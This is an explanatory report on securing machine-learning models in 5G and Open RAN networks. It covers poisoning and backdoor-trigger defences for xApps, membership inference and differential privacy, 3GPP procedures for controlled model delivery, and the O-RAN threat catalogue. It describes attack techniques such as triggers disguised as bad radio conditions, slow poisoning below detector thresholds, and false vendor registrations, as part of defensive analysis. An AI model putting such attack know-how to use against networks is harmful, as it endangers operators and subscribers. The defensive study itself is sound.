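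Their defence filters the xApp's inputs without changing the xApp. Normal measurements are correlated. For example, data rates fall and errors rise when the signal weakens. The filter uses a sample of clean operation to find the few directions in which the 160 numbers usually vary, then removes everything else from each new input. If *s* is a clean input (measured from the average), Δ the trigger and P the filter, then P(*s* + Δ) = P*s* + PΔ. When the trigger has no component in the normal directions, PΔ is zero and the xApp receives almost the same input as it would without the attack.

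Under that condition, the filter restored the xApp's full performance against all four attacks. This result is limited because the main experiments constructed the triggers to meet the condition. When Uddin and colleagues dropped it, the filter recovered less performance the more a trigger resembled normal variation, and in the worst case its alarm did no better than chance. A nonlinear classifier could still separate the triggered inputs perfectly, so better filters are possible. But an attacker who knows the network well will choose a trigger that looks like bad radio conditions.

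Other filters look for false reports before anyone uses them. In *KPI Poisoning*, Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025) emulated three base stations and 50 devices for three hours, recording six measurements per device every second. They replaced some of the reports with synthetic ones whose statistics they had inflated by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, and trained a neural network to detect them. It caught 62 to 99 per cent of the synthetic reports, and did best when the inflation was strong and the sequences of reports were long. Each check took 40 to 50 milliseconds, fast enough for many of the near-real-time RIC's control loops but not the quickest.

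The experiment used live inputs, but an operator could screen its archive in the same way, without the time pressure. The subtle attacks that screening misses also do less damage. In the load example, if an attacker changes 5 per cent of the reports from 50 to 60, a factor of 1.2, the average rises only to 50.5.

In the original example, a filter that catches 90 per cent of the false reports and wrongly discards 2 per cent of the honest ones would leave, on average, 0.5 false and 93.1 honest reports out of 100. The mean would drop from 52.5 to about 50.3. The drawback is that the discarded honest reports will mostly be unusual ones, from football matches, storms and New Year's Eve, which are especially important for training a load model.

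Robust training limits the influence of poisoned examples that get through. Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, Deep Partition Aggregation, in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*. The method uses a hash of each training example to assign it to one of *k* partitions, trains a separate model on each partition and combines the models' predictions by vote. Each example an attacker adds affects only one model, so it can change only one vote. If 12 of 15 models vote for the right answer and 3 for a particular wrong one, adding up to four examples cannot change the outcome.

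Losada's team poisoned between 5 and 40 per cent of the training set and used 15 partitions. Accuracy stayed around 80 per cent throughout. The attack caused errors on less than 1 per cent of the targeted examples when at most 15 per cent of the training set was poisoned, and on 28 per cent of them when 40 per cent was poisoned.

Two things limit what an operator can conclude from these figures. The data were CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, rather than network measurements. The guarantee about votes also doesn't apply at this scale, because 5 per cent of 50,000 photographs is 2,500, or about 167 in each of the 15 partitions. The method still worked in the experiments at the lower rates, but without that guarantee.

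Partitioning also lowers accuracy, since with 15 partitions each model learns from only a fifteenth of the data. The network used, ResNet-32, normally reaches about 92 per cent accuracy on these photographs when it trains on all of them. With 500 partitions, accuracy fell to roughly 50 per cent, and training used over 200 watt-hours more energy than with 15. If a model is meant to save electricity, this extra energy should be subtracted from the savings, though 200 watt-hours is tiny compared with what a base station consumes.

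No defence works against an unlimited amount of poisoned data. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) reports that average accuracy fell to 53 per cent, about the level of random guessing, when an attacker flipped every training label at the 70 most accurate nodes of a vehicle network. Filters and robust training both need most of the data to be unpoisoned, which may not be true of the data from a single cell.

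### What a trained model reveals about its data

A model can reveal some of its training data even if nobody copies the data. Membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether an example was in the training data, usually rely on models fitting their training examples slightly better than new ones. Strong attacks used to require training hundreds of imitation models for comparison. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, get better results with a few models that closely imitate the target's behaviour, using less than 5 per cent of the computation.

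Revealing that a record was in the training set is more serious when the records describe people than when they describe cell load, since everyone knows that the operator's cells are in the data. Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026), in *Secrets Everywhere*, audited models that predict where a person will go next. Two of their three datasets came from mobile networks, in Shanghai and Shenzhen. For each three-day movement record in the training set, they collected unseen records with a similar pattern of movement and compared the likelihood the model assigned to each one.

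If a model had learned only general patterns, about 10 per cent of the training records would rank in the top tenth of such a comparison. With a simple neural network, the figure was 67 per cent for Shenzhen and 22 per cent for Shanghai. In Shenzhen, people with regular routines stood out most, and strongly memorised records also tended to take fewer guesses to reconstruct. Limiting the model's size did not help, as the model with the smallest internal layers memorised most and predicted worst. However, each model was trained on only 2,000 records, and an operator's model trained on millions might memorise less.

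Totals can also reveal whether a person's data was included. Guan, Cretu and colleagues (2024), in *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data*, attacked tables that show only how many of 1,000 people were in each area in each hour. Their attacker knows some of the places a target has visited. The attacker uses the published counts to generate synthetic people with similar movements, combines them into many artificial tables, and adds the target to half of these. A classifier trained on the artificial tables then judges whether the real one includes the target.

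On phone records, the attack scored 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An operator's load counters are similar totals, so leaving out names and traces reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. A count over a million people would hide each person far better than a count over 1,000.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits by design what anyone can infer about a single record. It adds random noise to a computation so that the result would be nearly as probable without that record. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in exactly one record, M the randomised computation (such as training a model) and S any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

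Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The term δ, which should be tiny, allows for the chance that the bound fails. *A Differentially Private Federated Proximal Optimization Framework for Customer Churn Prediction* (2026) uses this definition to protect a model that predicts which subscribers will leave their operator.

The formula limits membership inference. If δ is zero and an attacker starts with even odds, the result can make them at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) certain that a record was in the data. That is 73 per cent for ε = 1 and 99.995 per cent for ε = 10, so the formula sets almost no limit at ε = 10.

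How well the data are protected also depends on whether the protection covers each visit separately or all of a person's visits together. Guan and colleagues repeated their attack on tables protected with ε = 1 per visit, and it still scored above 0.9. When the attacker knew only a random tenth of the target's visits, the attack scored 0.84 on the phone records. Privacy losses add up across visits, so ε = 1 per visit amounts to ε = 100 for someone with 100 recorded visits. Guan and colleagues conclude that the protection is effective only if it is strong and covers all of a person's visits, or at least all those in a day, and that few organisations apply such protection.

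The standard method for protecting tables of counts adds noise with an average size of Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one record can change the counts in total. At ε = 1, hiding one visit changes each count by about 1, while hiding a person who may appear in 100 counts changes each count by about 100. Noise of about 100 is tolerable for a stadium with 5,000 phones, but it makes the count for a village cell with 30 phones useless.

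For neural networks, engineers mostly use a method called DP-SGD. At each training step, the program computes each example's adjustment to the weights separately, scales down any adjustment above a fixed size, sums the adjustments and adds random noise to the total. The scaling stops a single unusual record from having a large influence, and the noise hides what influence remains. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that each pass through the data takes 10 to 30 times longer because the program must process every example separately.

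The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the task:

- *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning in Internet of Vehicle Applications* (2025) cites an experiment on predicting vehicles' paths in which noise during training reduced accuracy from 87.76 to 77.55 per cent.
- *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?* (2025) tested models that generate artificial movement records. With DP-SGD these kept the overall shape of a city but lost details such as the road network, and the paper concludes that the loss rules out most applications.
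- *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) used genetic data. At ε = 200 the attack's accuracy fell by about 28 per cent, to 38 per cent, and the model remained 80 to 85 per cent accurate. At ε = 10 the attack came close to guessing, but so did the model, with an accuracy of 16 to 47 per cent.

In the genetic experiment, the noise added at ε = 200 made a real attack less successful, even though the formal privacy guarantee at that level has no practical value. At ε = 10 the guarantee was still weak, and the model was already useless. Noise usually does less harm to models trained on larger datasets, because the same amount is spread over more people. An operator with millions of subscribers should therefore get better results, but how much better is an open question for network models.

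Designers also have to choose where to add the noise. *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) adds it to the traffic data before training, so the party that trains the model never handles exact values. Adharapurapu, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Research Report on Data Privacy-Preserving Techniques for O-RAN*, generally prefer to add it to the model's updates during training, which tends to preserve more accuracy but requires trust in whoever adds it. They also want tamper-proof logs of how much privacy each application has used up, because the values of ε add up across uses of the same data. Under simple addition, a model retrained every week at ε = 1 on the same subscribers reaches ε = 52 in a year. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but the total still grows with each retraining.

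Differential privacy cannot replace the defences against poisoning, because it limits the effect of one record, whereas poisoning 5 per cent of the 35 million load reports involves 1.75 million records. It is probably not worth using for the load model, because the operator can instead leave out the traces, train on totals over many people and restrict who may query the result. A model of individual movements cannot be protected as easily, because it has to learn those movements.

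An operator can at least measure how much such a model leaks before releasing it. Adharapurapu and colleagues recommend simulating membership attacks to check whether the noise is sufficient, and the attack from Du and colleagues makes this practical because it needs fewer resources. If the attack succeeds, the protection is inadequate. A better attack may still succeed later where this one fails, whereas a correctly implemented guarantee with a small ε also covers attacks not yet invented.

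## How does the 5G core control who receives a trained model?

A model often has to leave the MTLF that trained it. The AnLF that uses it may come from another vendor, and the ADRF that stores it in the meantime may come from a third vendor or run on rented cloud servers. The vendor that trained the model wants only approved functions to read it. 3GPP's *Study on security aspects of enablers for network automation* (2023) explains why the core's existing access control could not ensure this and compares nine designs that might do so. 3GPP then combined parts of several of them in its 5G security specification.

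### What an ordinary token leaves open

In the 5G core, an access token normally covers a service, or at most certain operations or resources within one. Suppose an ADRF holds vendor A's cell-load model and vendor B's anomaly detector. An AnLF with a token for the ADRF's retrieval service could request either file. The token shows that the NRF allows this AnLF to retrieve models, but not whether vendor A agreed to share its cell-load model.

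According to the study, the ADRF "cannot be considered as a fully trusted entity", because models are exposed while stored there. An intruder who takes over the ADRF can read and pass on every unencrypted model it stores. Better tokens would not prevent this, since the ADRF checks them.

3GPP derived three requirements from these problems. The network must protect a model all the way from its producer to its user, the producer must decide who may have it, and any function that stores the model must be able to check that decision.

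### The designs that 3GPP compared

Solution 1 requires the fewest changes. It uses existing fields in a function's NRF entry to list the operations that a type of function, or a single named function, may use. An ADRF would list model retrieval there for the approved AnLFs, and the NRF would refuse tokens to the rest. This needs no new messages, but an AnLF approved for one model gets access to every model in the ADRF. If the ADRF answers a request with the file's address instead of the file, the token also controls only who receives the address, not who uses it to download the model.

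Solution 3 makes the token specific to a model. The MTLF stores each model with a description of the functions allowed to receive it, and registers the same details with the NRF. An AnLF names the model in its token request, and the NRF issues a token for that model if the details match. The ADRF checks the token, records the AnLF's identity and returns the file's address. When the AnLF starts the download, it must present a signed statement of its identity, which the ADRF compares with its record, so a stolen address is not enough to download the model.

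The drawbacks of Solution 3 are mostly administrative. The ADRF and the NRF hold separate copies of the permissions, which must match, and each new model must be registered. An MTLF that retrains 50 models a week and gives each version a new identifier would have to change its NRF entry 2,600 times a year. Solution 3 also leaves the models unencrypted, so an intruder in the ADRF can still read them.

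Solutions 2 and 4 deal with that intruder. In both, the MTLF encrypts the model before storing it in the ADRF and keeps the key. An AnLF gets the encrypted file from the ADRF and the key from the MTLF, so the ADRF never holds a readable copy. In Solution 2, the MTLF sends the key together with a credential, and the ADRF releases the file only to a function that presents this credential. In Solution 4, the MTLF generates two keys for each model, one to encrypt it and one to detect changes, and gives them an expiry time. The AnLF requests the keys through a new service. When the keys expire, the MTLF deletes them and the ADRF deletes the file.

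The study argues for encryption mainly because a model may end up in a public cloud, where a copy could cost its vendor revenue or help a competitor. Database permissions would not be enough, because they depend on whoever runs the database. Encryption by the MTLF also protects against thieves who never request a token, such as a cloud administrator or a technician who copies the ADRF's disk.

Encrypting stored models requires the MTLF to keep at least one key for each model and be reachable when an AnLF needs the keys. If the MTLF loses a key, the stored copy can't be decrypted. Solution 2 includes no method for replacing or withdrawing keys. Solution 4 protects the keys only on each link between functions, so an intruder in a relay could read them. Many operators route messages between core functions through such a relay, called the Service Communication Proxy.

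In Solution 7, the MTLF closes that gap by encrypting the model's key with the AnLF's public key, so the proxy can't read the key it relays. 3GPP counts the extra processing at both ends as a drawback, but it should be slight because the slow public-key step covers a key of perhaps 32 bytes, not the 8 MB model.

Solutions 10 and 13 are also relevant to what 3GPP eventually adopted. Solution 10 uses an address that works only once, so it is of little use to anyone who later finds it in a log. In Solution 13, the MTLF itself checks the AnLF's vendor and sends the ADRF a list of the functions that may retrieve each model.

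### The procedure in the current specification

The adopted procedure is Annex X.10 of the 5G security specification. In the edition that 3GPP (2026) produced in January 2026, an AnLF obtains a model from an ADRF as follows:

1. The MTLF registers with the NRF, giving an interoperability indicator for each type of analytics. The AnLF registers too, giving its vendor's identifier.
2. The MTLF encrypts the model and stores it in the ADRF. It can attach a list of functions that may retrieve the model. If it attaches none, only the MTLF itself may do so.
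3. The AnLF asks the NRF for an MTLF that has models for the analytics it needs. It then requests a token, stating its vendor and the type of analytics.
4. The NRF checks that the AnLF may use the MTLF's service and that the indicator for this type of analytics includes the AnLF's vendor. If so, it issues a token that names the type of analytics.
5. The AnLF sends its request and the token to the MTLF. The MTLF authenticates the AnLF, verifies the token, selects a model and adds this individual AnLF to the model's list.
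6. The MTLF sends the new list to the ADRF, which accepts it only from the MTLF that stored the model.
7. The MTLF sends the AnLF the model's identifier and the identity of the ADRF.
8. The AnLF requests a second token from the NRF, for the ADRF's service.
9. The ADRF authenticates the AnLF, verifies the second token and checks that the AnLF is on the model's list. It then returns the file's address.
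10. The AnLF downloads the file and decrypts it by whatever method the vendor has chosen.

The tokens here are less specific than in Solution 3 because they specify a type of analytics or a service, but not a model. The MTLF decides which model to release, and the ADRF enforces that decision using the list. The NRF therefore doesn't need a record of individual models, which avoids the 2,600 updates a year. The list identifies individual functions, so a second AnLF from the same vendor has to make its own request.

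Much of this was already in 3GPP's draft of August 2023, but the current text differs in ways that affect security. In the draft, every retrieval from an ADRF required the second token and a check against the list. Now the MTLF can send the file's address directly in step 7, and the AnLF then skips steps 8 and 9, which weakens the checks. The current edition also leaves the download method to implementers, so an ADRF can comply with X.10 without checking who uses the address. Someone who found the address in a log might be able to fetch the encrypted file.

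The download needs its own check on both routes, because even the longer one ends with an address. An operator could require the signed identity from Solution 3 or the single-use address from Solution 10. It could also configure its MTLFs never to send an ADRF address directly.

Another change applies when an AnLF asks a nearby MTLF for a model that only a different MTLF has. The nearby MTLF can now request the model on the AnLF's behalf if the indicator at the source MTLF includes the vendors of both the AnLF and the nearby MTLF. The NRF authenticates the AnLF and the nearby MTLF, and the token names both. If another AnLF later requests the same model, the nearby MTLF must repeat the checks before it sends its copy.

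The NRF also checks that every vendor in the requesting MTLF's indicator is in the indicator of the MTLF that provides the model. Suppose vendor A's MTLF lists vendors A and B for load forecasts, and vendor B's MTLF requests the model. If B's indicator for load forecasts lists only B, the request can go ahead. If it lists B and D, the NRF refuses the token, because D could otherwise get A's model from B. The check covers only the lists that the two MTLFs have registered, so it can't stop someone at B from emailing the file to D.

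The current edition also swaps the two names in the token for collecting data through a DCCF, so the DCCF is now the token's subject and the additional field identifies the NWDAF. An NRF built to Release 16 therefore checks only the DCCF, which must itself check whether the NWDAF may have the data.

### A request from vendor B and one from vendor C

Suppose vendor A's MTLF trains the cell-load model and stores it, encrypted, in an ADRF on a public cloud. The MTLF's interoperability indicator for load forecasts lists vendors A and B. The operator also runs an AnLF from vendor B and one from vendor C, and both request the model.

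The NRF finds B in the indicator and issues the first token to B's AnLF. The MTLF adds the AnLF to the model's list, and the ADRF finds it there and returns the address. The AnLF downloads the file and decrypts it with a key that A and B have arranged to share. For C's AnLF, the process stops at step 4 because the NRF doesn't find C in the indicator and refuses the token, so A's MTLF never receives the request.

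There are other ways to go after the same model, and different parts of the procedure stop them.

| Attempt | What X.10 does about it |
|---|---|
| C's AnLF skips the MTLF and goes to the ADRF with a token for other models stored there. | The ADRF doesn't find it on this model's list and refuses. |
| Someone outside the list learns the file's address. | X.10 requires no check at the download, but the file is encrypted. |
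| An intruder takes over the ADRF. | The lists no longer matter, because the intruder controls the function that checks them. The file is still encrypted. |
| Someone registers C's AnLF as a product of vendor B. | The NRF, the MTLF and the ADRF all approve it. Only the key can still stop it. |
| An intruder takes over B's AnLF after it has decrypted the model. | Nothing. |

A false registration works because the MTLF cannot independently verify a vendor's identity and, as 3GPP notes, relies on the NRF to do so. Several designs in the 2023 study assumed that the NRF could verify it, but the study did not settle how. An intruder with an administrator's password could create a false registration, as could an engineer who made a typing error.

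Whether C can read the model depends on how AnLFs get their keys. If A gave B the key privately, C's falsely registered AnLF receives a file it can't read. If A's MTLF automatically sends the key to any function with a valid token, C gets the model.

The indicator is also coarse, because it admits all of a vendor's functions for a given type of analytics. If B had six AnLFs in the network and only one needed the load model, the NRF would issue tokens to all six. An MTLF can be stricter, since it makes the final decision on each model, but someone has to configure it with a list of the functions that need each one.

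### After an approved function has decrypted the model

An intruder who takes over B's AnLF while it is making forecasts can copy the decrypted weights from its memory. All the checks in X.10 took place earlier, and encryption no longer protects the weights. The intruder can then run the copy elsewhere, sell it, or study it to learn which inputs make it put a busy cell to sleep.

An intruder who has captured an AnLF may also get future versions of its model. The AnLF subscribes to the model, and the MTLF notifies it when a retrained version is ready. The 2023 draft of 3GPP's authorisation rules does not apply tokens to notifications, so the first token's expiry alone would not end the subscription. When the intruder needs a new token for the ADRF, the captured AnLF can request one under its own name. If the operator retrained the model every month, an intruder who stayed as long as the one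 at SK Telecom would collect more than 40 versions.

Once the operator discovers the intrusion, it should end the subscription, remove the AnLF from the NRF so that the AnLF can't obtain new tokens, and remove the AnLF from the model's list. X.10 specifies how an MTLF adds a function to that list but not how to remove one, so the operator should test removal before an emergency. The MTLF then needs a new key for the model's next version. These measures protect future models but can't recover the copy already taken.

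How the vendor assigns keys determines how many models an intruder can read with a stolen key. Suppose vendor A supplies ten models to each of 20 operators. If it encrypts all 200 files with one key, an intruder who extracts that key from a single AnLF can read any of the files they obtain, including those of the other 19 operators. If each file has its own key, the intruder can read only the models that this AnLF was allowed to have. Both arrangements are compatible with X.10.

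Hardware-protected areas could make it harder to copy the weights from a captured AnLF, but X.10 does not require them. It also does not require the AnLF to delete a decrypted model it no longer uses.

### Should 3GPP standardise the encryption?

Under X.10, the MTLF stores the model in encrypted form unless it and the ADRF are part of the same system, come from the same vendor and are in the same operator's security domain. The vendor chooses the encryption method. 3GPP does not specify how keys reach the functions that need them, and it leaves the operator and its suppliers to agree on the level of trust between the MTLF, the ADRF and the AnLF.

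The exception makes sense when one company's MTLF and ADRF share a server in the operator's own building. An intruder who controls that server can probably read the model in the MTLF anyway, so a second layer of encryption adds little protection. The operator should still encrypt the disks.

Even the main rule is worded as a statement of fact. It uses "is stored", whereas 3GPP's drafting conventions use "shall" for requirements. Most of the steps in X.10 are worded the same way, so this one verb is weak evidence of what 3GPP intended. An operator that wants encryption should still put it in the contract.

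There are good reasons to leave the encryption method to vendors, as Solutions 11, 12 and 13 all did. Model files are often in proprietary formats, so A and B already need a private agreement before B's AnLF can run A's model, and adding a key to that agreement is little extra work. Vendors can also replace a weak cipher without waiting for a new release of the standards. Finally, because A gives B the key privately, the protection it provides doesn't depend on the operator's NRF, so it can stop C's falsely registered AnLF.

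The case for a standard is strongest in a network with many suppliers. If five vendors all share models with one another, they form 20 pairs of producer and user, and each pair might need its own arrangement. With a common method, each vendor would build it once, and the operator would know how the models were protected. At present, a vendor could use an outdated cipher, or keep the key in a plain text file next to the model, and still truthfully call the model encrypted.

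A standard could also deal with tampering, which encryption alone may not reveal. In some common forms of encryption, each bit of the encrypted file corresponds to one bit of the original. An intruder in the ADRF who knew the file's layout could flip the bit that holds a weight's sign, turning 0.5 into −0.5, without the key. Authenticated encryption adds a check value that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Solution 4 had a separate key to detect tampering, but X.10 requires only an encrypted format.

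A standard key service would have drawbacks too. It would attract attackers, because whoever controlled it could decrypt every model, and a design flaw in it would affect all vendors at once. If the service released keys to any function with a valid token, it would also remove the protection that private keys give against a false registration.

A common minimum standard seems better than a complete standard or none. 3GPP could require authenticated encryption, a separate key for each model, and delivery of that key encrypted with the recipient's public key, as in Solution 7. Vendors could keep their own file formats and add a private key on top. Until then, operators can ask for these protections, and a tested way to withdraw a key, when they buy the equipment.

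Apart from encryption, most of X.10 is ordinary access control that would suit any valuable file. But the interoperability indicator, the list for each model and the rule on encrypted storage are specific to models, so 3GPP does have some security controls for AI. The same annex has rules on which functions may train a model together. Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei, which compete to sell 5G core equipment, were among the companies that submitted 3GPP's 2023 draft.

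However, the controls in X.10 cover only model delivery. They do not detect whether a model was trained on poisoned data, or prevent someone from later sending a properly functioning AnLF from an approved vendor enough queries to rebuild the model from its answers.

### Models for positioning

Release 19 extended the procedure to models that locate phones. The Location Management Function (LMF), the part of the core that calculates positions, can use a model trained by an MTLF to turn radio measurements into a location. Under Annex X.11, the LMF obtains this model in the same way as an AnLF obtains a load model. The LMF registers its vendor with the NRF, and the MTLF registers which vendors may obtain its positioning models. An MTLF could therefore share its load models with vendor B but not its positioning models.

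This separation is useful because positioning models are more sensitive than load models. Someone who stole a positioning model and could also intercept a phone's radio measurements might be able to calculate where the phone was, which a stolen load model would not help them do.

Where regional law or the operator's policy calls for it, X.11 also requires the subscriber's consent to use their data to train a positioning model or monitor its performance. The LMF enforces this. To locate a phone with the finished model, the network needs only the subscriber's existing privacy settings for location services. A subscriber could therefore refuse to let their data train the model and still have their phone located by it.

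Not all operators will get these additions soon, because equipment built to older releases stays in service for years and 3GPP continues to correct the older texts. standard.md's *ETSI iulie 2026* (2026) lists ETSI's publications for that month, including a new edition of the Release 18 security specification. Buyers should therefore check which release a product follows before assuming that X.11 covers it.

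### Models for outside applications, and 6G

3GPP has also defined AI/ML enablement (AIMLE), a service that helps applications outside the core use machine learning, for example in particular industries. X.10 is hard to apply to AIMLE because the procedure relies on the NRF's records of core functions, while an outside application normally reaches the core through the Network Exposure Function.

A draft study by 3GPP (2026), TR 33.786, treats secure access to AIMLE's models as one of its two main issues and proposes a procedure for authorising that access. The February 2026 draft is version 0.4.0. A 3GPP study reaches version 1 when the working group presents it to its parent body for information, so this one was still at an early stage. But the July list from standard.md already includes AIMLE's detailed protocols for Release 19, so companies can build the service before 3GPP has finished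 working out who should get its models.

6G has no binding rules yet. 3GPP is studying 6G, including its security, in Release 20 and plans to write the first specifications in Release 21. That leaves time to decide how keys reach the functions that need them, and whether the function that stores a model must check who downloads it.

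## How are models protected in Open RAN, where software from many suppliers runs together?

In the 5G core, a vendor's main concern is which functions obtain its model. In Open RAN, the vendor also has to consider competitors' software, because an xApp containing its model can run on the same servers as their xApps and take its inputs from the same database.

### Where Open RAN trains, stores and runs models

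Open RAN splits a base station into a radio unit at the antenna, a distributed unit for fast signal processing, and a central unit for slower tasks such as managing connections. The near-real-time RIC controls the distributed and central units. The non-real-time RIC is part of Service Management and Orchestration (SMO), the system that also installs software and collects measurements.

An operator would probably train the cell-load model in the SMO, which holds the year of measurements. An rApp can request training and deployment there through the standard R1 interface. That part of the design is still changing. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) includes revised data formats for training and deploying models, and a new use case for storing them.

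The finished model can run in an rApp, which turns its forecasts into policies for the near-real-time RIC, or in an xApp, which acts on them directly. Its data pass over several interfaces, for which O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) lists these protections:

| Interface | What it connects | What it carries for a model | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | Base station units and the SMO | Measurements for training | TLS |
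| E2 | Base station units and the near-real-time RIC | Live measurements and commands | IPsec |
| A1 | The two RICs | Policies and additional information | TLS |
| R1 | rApps and the non-real-time RIC | Data, and requests to train or deploy | TLS |
| Y1 | The near-real-time RIC and users of its analytics, some outside the operator's trusted network | Results | TLS |

The near-real-time RIC stores measurements in a database that xApps reach through the Shared Data Layer. Sharing the database reduces traffic, as the DCCF does in the core, but one false value can cause errors in every xApp that reads it.

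Open RAN's standard interfaces let an operator choose a supplier for each task, so it might buy an xApp for energy saving from vendor A, one for traffic steering from vendor B and one for interference detection from a start-up. If each of ten xApps from different companies had an independent 1 per cent chance of being malicious or compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one was would be 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 per cent. If all ten can write to the whole database, vendor A's model is exposed to that combined risk, however good vendor A's own security is.

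### The threats in the Alliance's catalogue

The threat model that ETSI published in June 2025 covers machine learning so briefly because it reproduces version 3 of the O-RAN Alliance's document. O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025) reports adding 39 AI-related threats during 2024. It took them from lists by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Version 5 of the threat model gives each threat an identifier and names the assets it affects, most of which have codes of their own. These are a few of the entries:

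| Identifier | What the attacker does | Main assets named |
|---|---|---|
| T-AIML-IM-1 | Inserts or changes training examples | Training and test data (ASSET-D-25), trained model (D-26), its predictions (D-27) |
| T-AIML-DP-03 | Uses knowledge of thresholds and hyperparameters to poison the data slowly | Training and test data, trained model, xApps and rApps |
| T-AIML-ME-01 | Steals a model to avoid the cost of developing one | Trained model, database with xApp and base station data, software of both RICs |
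| T-AIML-MP-01 | Edits the file that holds the weights | Trained model (D-26), xApps and rApps (C-12), predictions (D-27) |
| T-AIML-SC-03 | Hides code in a model that stays dormant until a trigger arrives | Trained model, xApps and rApps, software of both RICs |
| T-AIML-EL-01 | Works out a model's layers, and possibly hyperparameters, from its energy use and timing | Trained model (D-26), software of both RICs (C-02, C-11), accelerator firmware (C-30) |

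The catalogue's entries on membership inference treat hyperparameters as part of the trained model. Keeping hyperparameters secret matters because an attacker who knows a detector's threshold can poison its data slowly enough to stay unnoticed (T-AIML-DP-03).

Some entries are less specific to mobile networks. The one on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model) mentions self-driving cars and healthcare. Operators therefore have to work out which entries apply to their own xApps. They should start from version 9, released by July 2026, which revises the assets listed for some of the AI threats.

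### Which documents bind a supplier

The O-RAN ALLIANCE reclassified the threat model from a specification to a technical report because it contains no requirements. The Alliance's *Data Privacy Preserving Techniques for O-RAN* (2025) is also a study. It examines the data that xApps and rApps share over the A1, Y1 and E2 interfaces, and compares privacy techniques such as differential privacy and computing on encrypted data.

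A separate specification uses "shall" to mark what a compliant product must do. The Alliance is an industry body, so these requirements bind a supplier only if it claims compliance or an operator writes them into a contract.

The edition matters a great deal here. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) reproduces version 9.1, which has detailed rules for xApps but no section on AI. The Alliance's own specification had reached version 14 by February 2026, and O-RAN ALLIANCE lists fourteen mandatory headings for AI security, up from eight a year earlier. They cover, among other things:

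- the integrity and confidentiality of models, and control over who may use them;
- secure sources for data, and prevention of poisoning;
- adversarial training, which means training a model on manipulated inputs so that it learns to resist them;
- differential privacy, combinations of several models, and explainable models;
- hiding a model's energy use and timing.

A contract that cites only the ETSI edition would leave out that whole section.

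Some headings are easier for an operator to check than others. An operator can test whether a model store refuses an unauthorised request, but "differential privacy" means little without a value for ε, and "explainable models" has no obvious criterion for passing. A buyer should ask for the exact clause, the setting and the test result behind each heading.

### Authorising each application

The rules on identity are much more concrete. Under the specification that ETSI published, a new xApp registers with the near-real-time RIC as follows:

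1. The SMO gives the xApp the RIC's address, a certificate for recognising the RIC, and an initial credential such as an access token.
2. The xApp opens a TLS connection, generates a private and a public key, and sends the credential with a request for its own certificate.
3. The RIC checks the credential, and checks that the xApp holds the private key. It then creates a random identifier for this running copy of the xApp.
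4. The operator's certificate authority issues a certificate that contains the identifier.
5. The RIC returns the certificate and the identifier. The xApp uses them from then on to prove who it is and to request services.

In step 2, only the RIC has a certificate, so the RIC can verify the xApp only by its initial credential. Someone who steals an unused credential could register their own program and receive a genuine certificate. The credential should therefore work only once and expire quickly.

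The RIC must authenticate an xApp that registers for the database and authorise its access to the data. It must also be able to hide services from an xApp. The operator's policies can limit which base station units an xApp may subscribe to, and only authorised xApps may send commands.

For ordinary requests, the xApp presents an access token, much as functions do in the core. Time-critical connections, such as those for E2, use IPsec, and the specification's summary of controls lists no authorisation method for them. IPsec authenticates the machine or program at the other end but does not determine whether it may switch off a cell, so the RIC has to check that before it passes on a command.

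### Least privilege on shared data

Least privilege means giving each application only the access its task requires. The xApp rules in the ETSI edition make this a guideline by using "should" instead of "shall". But the Alliance's 2026 summary lists least-privilege authorisation among the mandatory requirements for programming interfaces, so a buyer has grounds to insist on it.

In the cell-load example, only the RIC component that receives E2 reports should be able to write measurements. Vendor A's xApp would read them and write forecasts. Vendor B's traffic-steering xApp would read the measurements and forecasts but write only its own decisions. An intruder who took over vendor B's xApp could make bad steering decisions but could not change the load measurements that vendor A's model receives.

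This only works if the database can grant separate permissions for each kind of data. If all measurements and forecasts are in one section, an xApp that can write any of them can overwrite all of them. Read access needs limits too, because an xApp that sees another model's inputs and forecasts can use them to train an imitation.

The RIC must also check data it receives over E2 and log any failed checks. In practice, it checks that values are within a permitted range and don't arrive too fast, so a false but plausible load value still passes.

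### Separating and vetting applications

Database permissions do not help if one xApp can read another's memory. Each xApp normally runs in a container, and containers on the same server share its kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, which adds a barrier but uses more memory.

An admission controller is a program that checks each request to start a container against the operator's rules. It could refuse any xApp that asks for administrator rights on the server or access to its disks. The O-RAN ALLIANCE reports that it has strengthened its requirements for admission controllers and for isolating containers and virtual machines. Even perfect memory isolation would not remove the timing signals described in T-AIML-EL-01, because programs sharing a processor can measurably slow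 each other down. An operator can avoid this by running competitors' models on separate servers.

The operator first decides whether to admit the application. The supplier signs the package and provides a list of its software components, and the SMO checks the signature. These checks help establish where the software came from and whether it has known flaws, but they reveal little about how the software will behave.

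The operator can test an xApp by running it in an emulated network and recording every item of data it requests. An interference detector that tries to write load reports should be rejected at this stage. The operator could then connect the xApp to live data for a few weeks, without permission to send commands, and compare its proposed actions with those of the existing system. These tests would catch an xApp that requests too much access or performs badly. Like ordinary acceptance tests, they would probably miss a dormant backdoor of the kind described in T-AIML-SC-03.

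### What malicious xApps did in experiments

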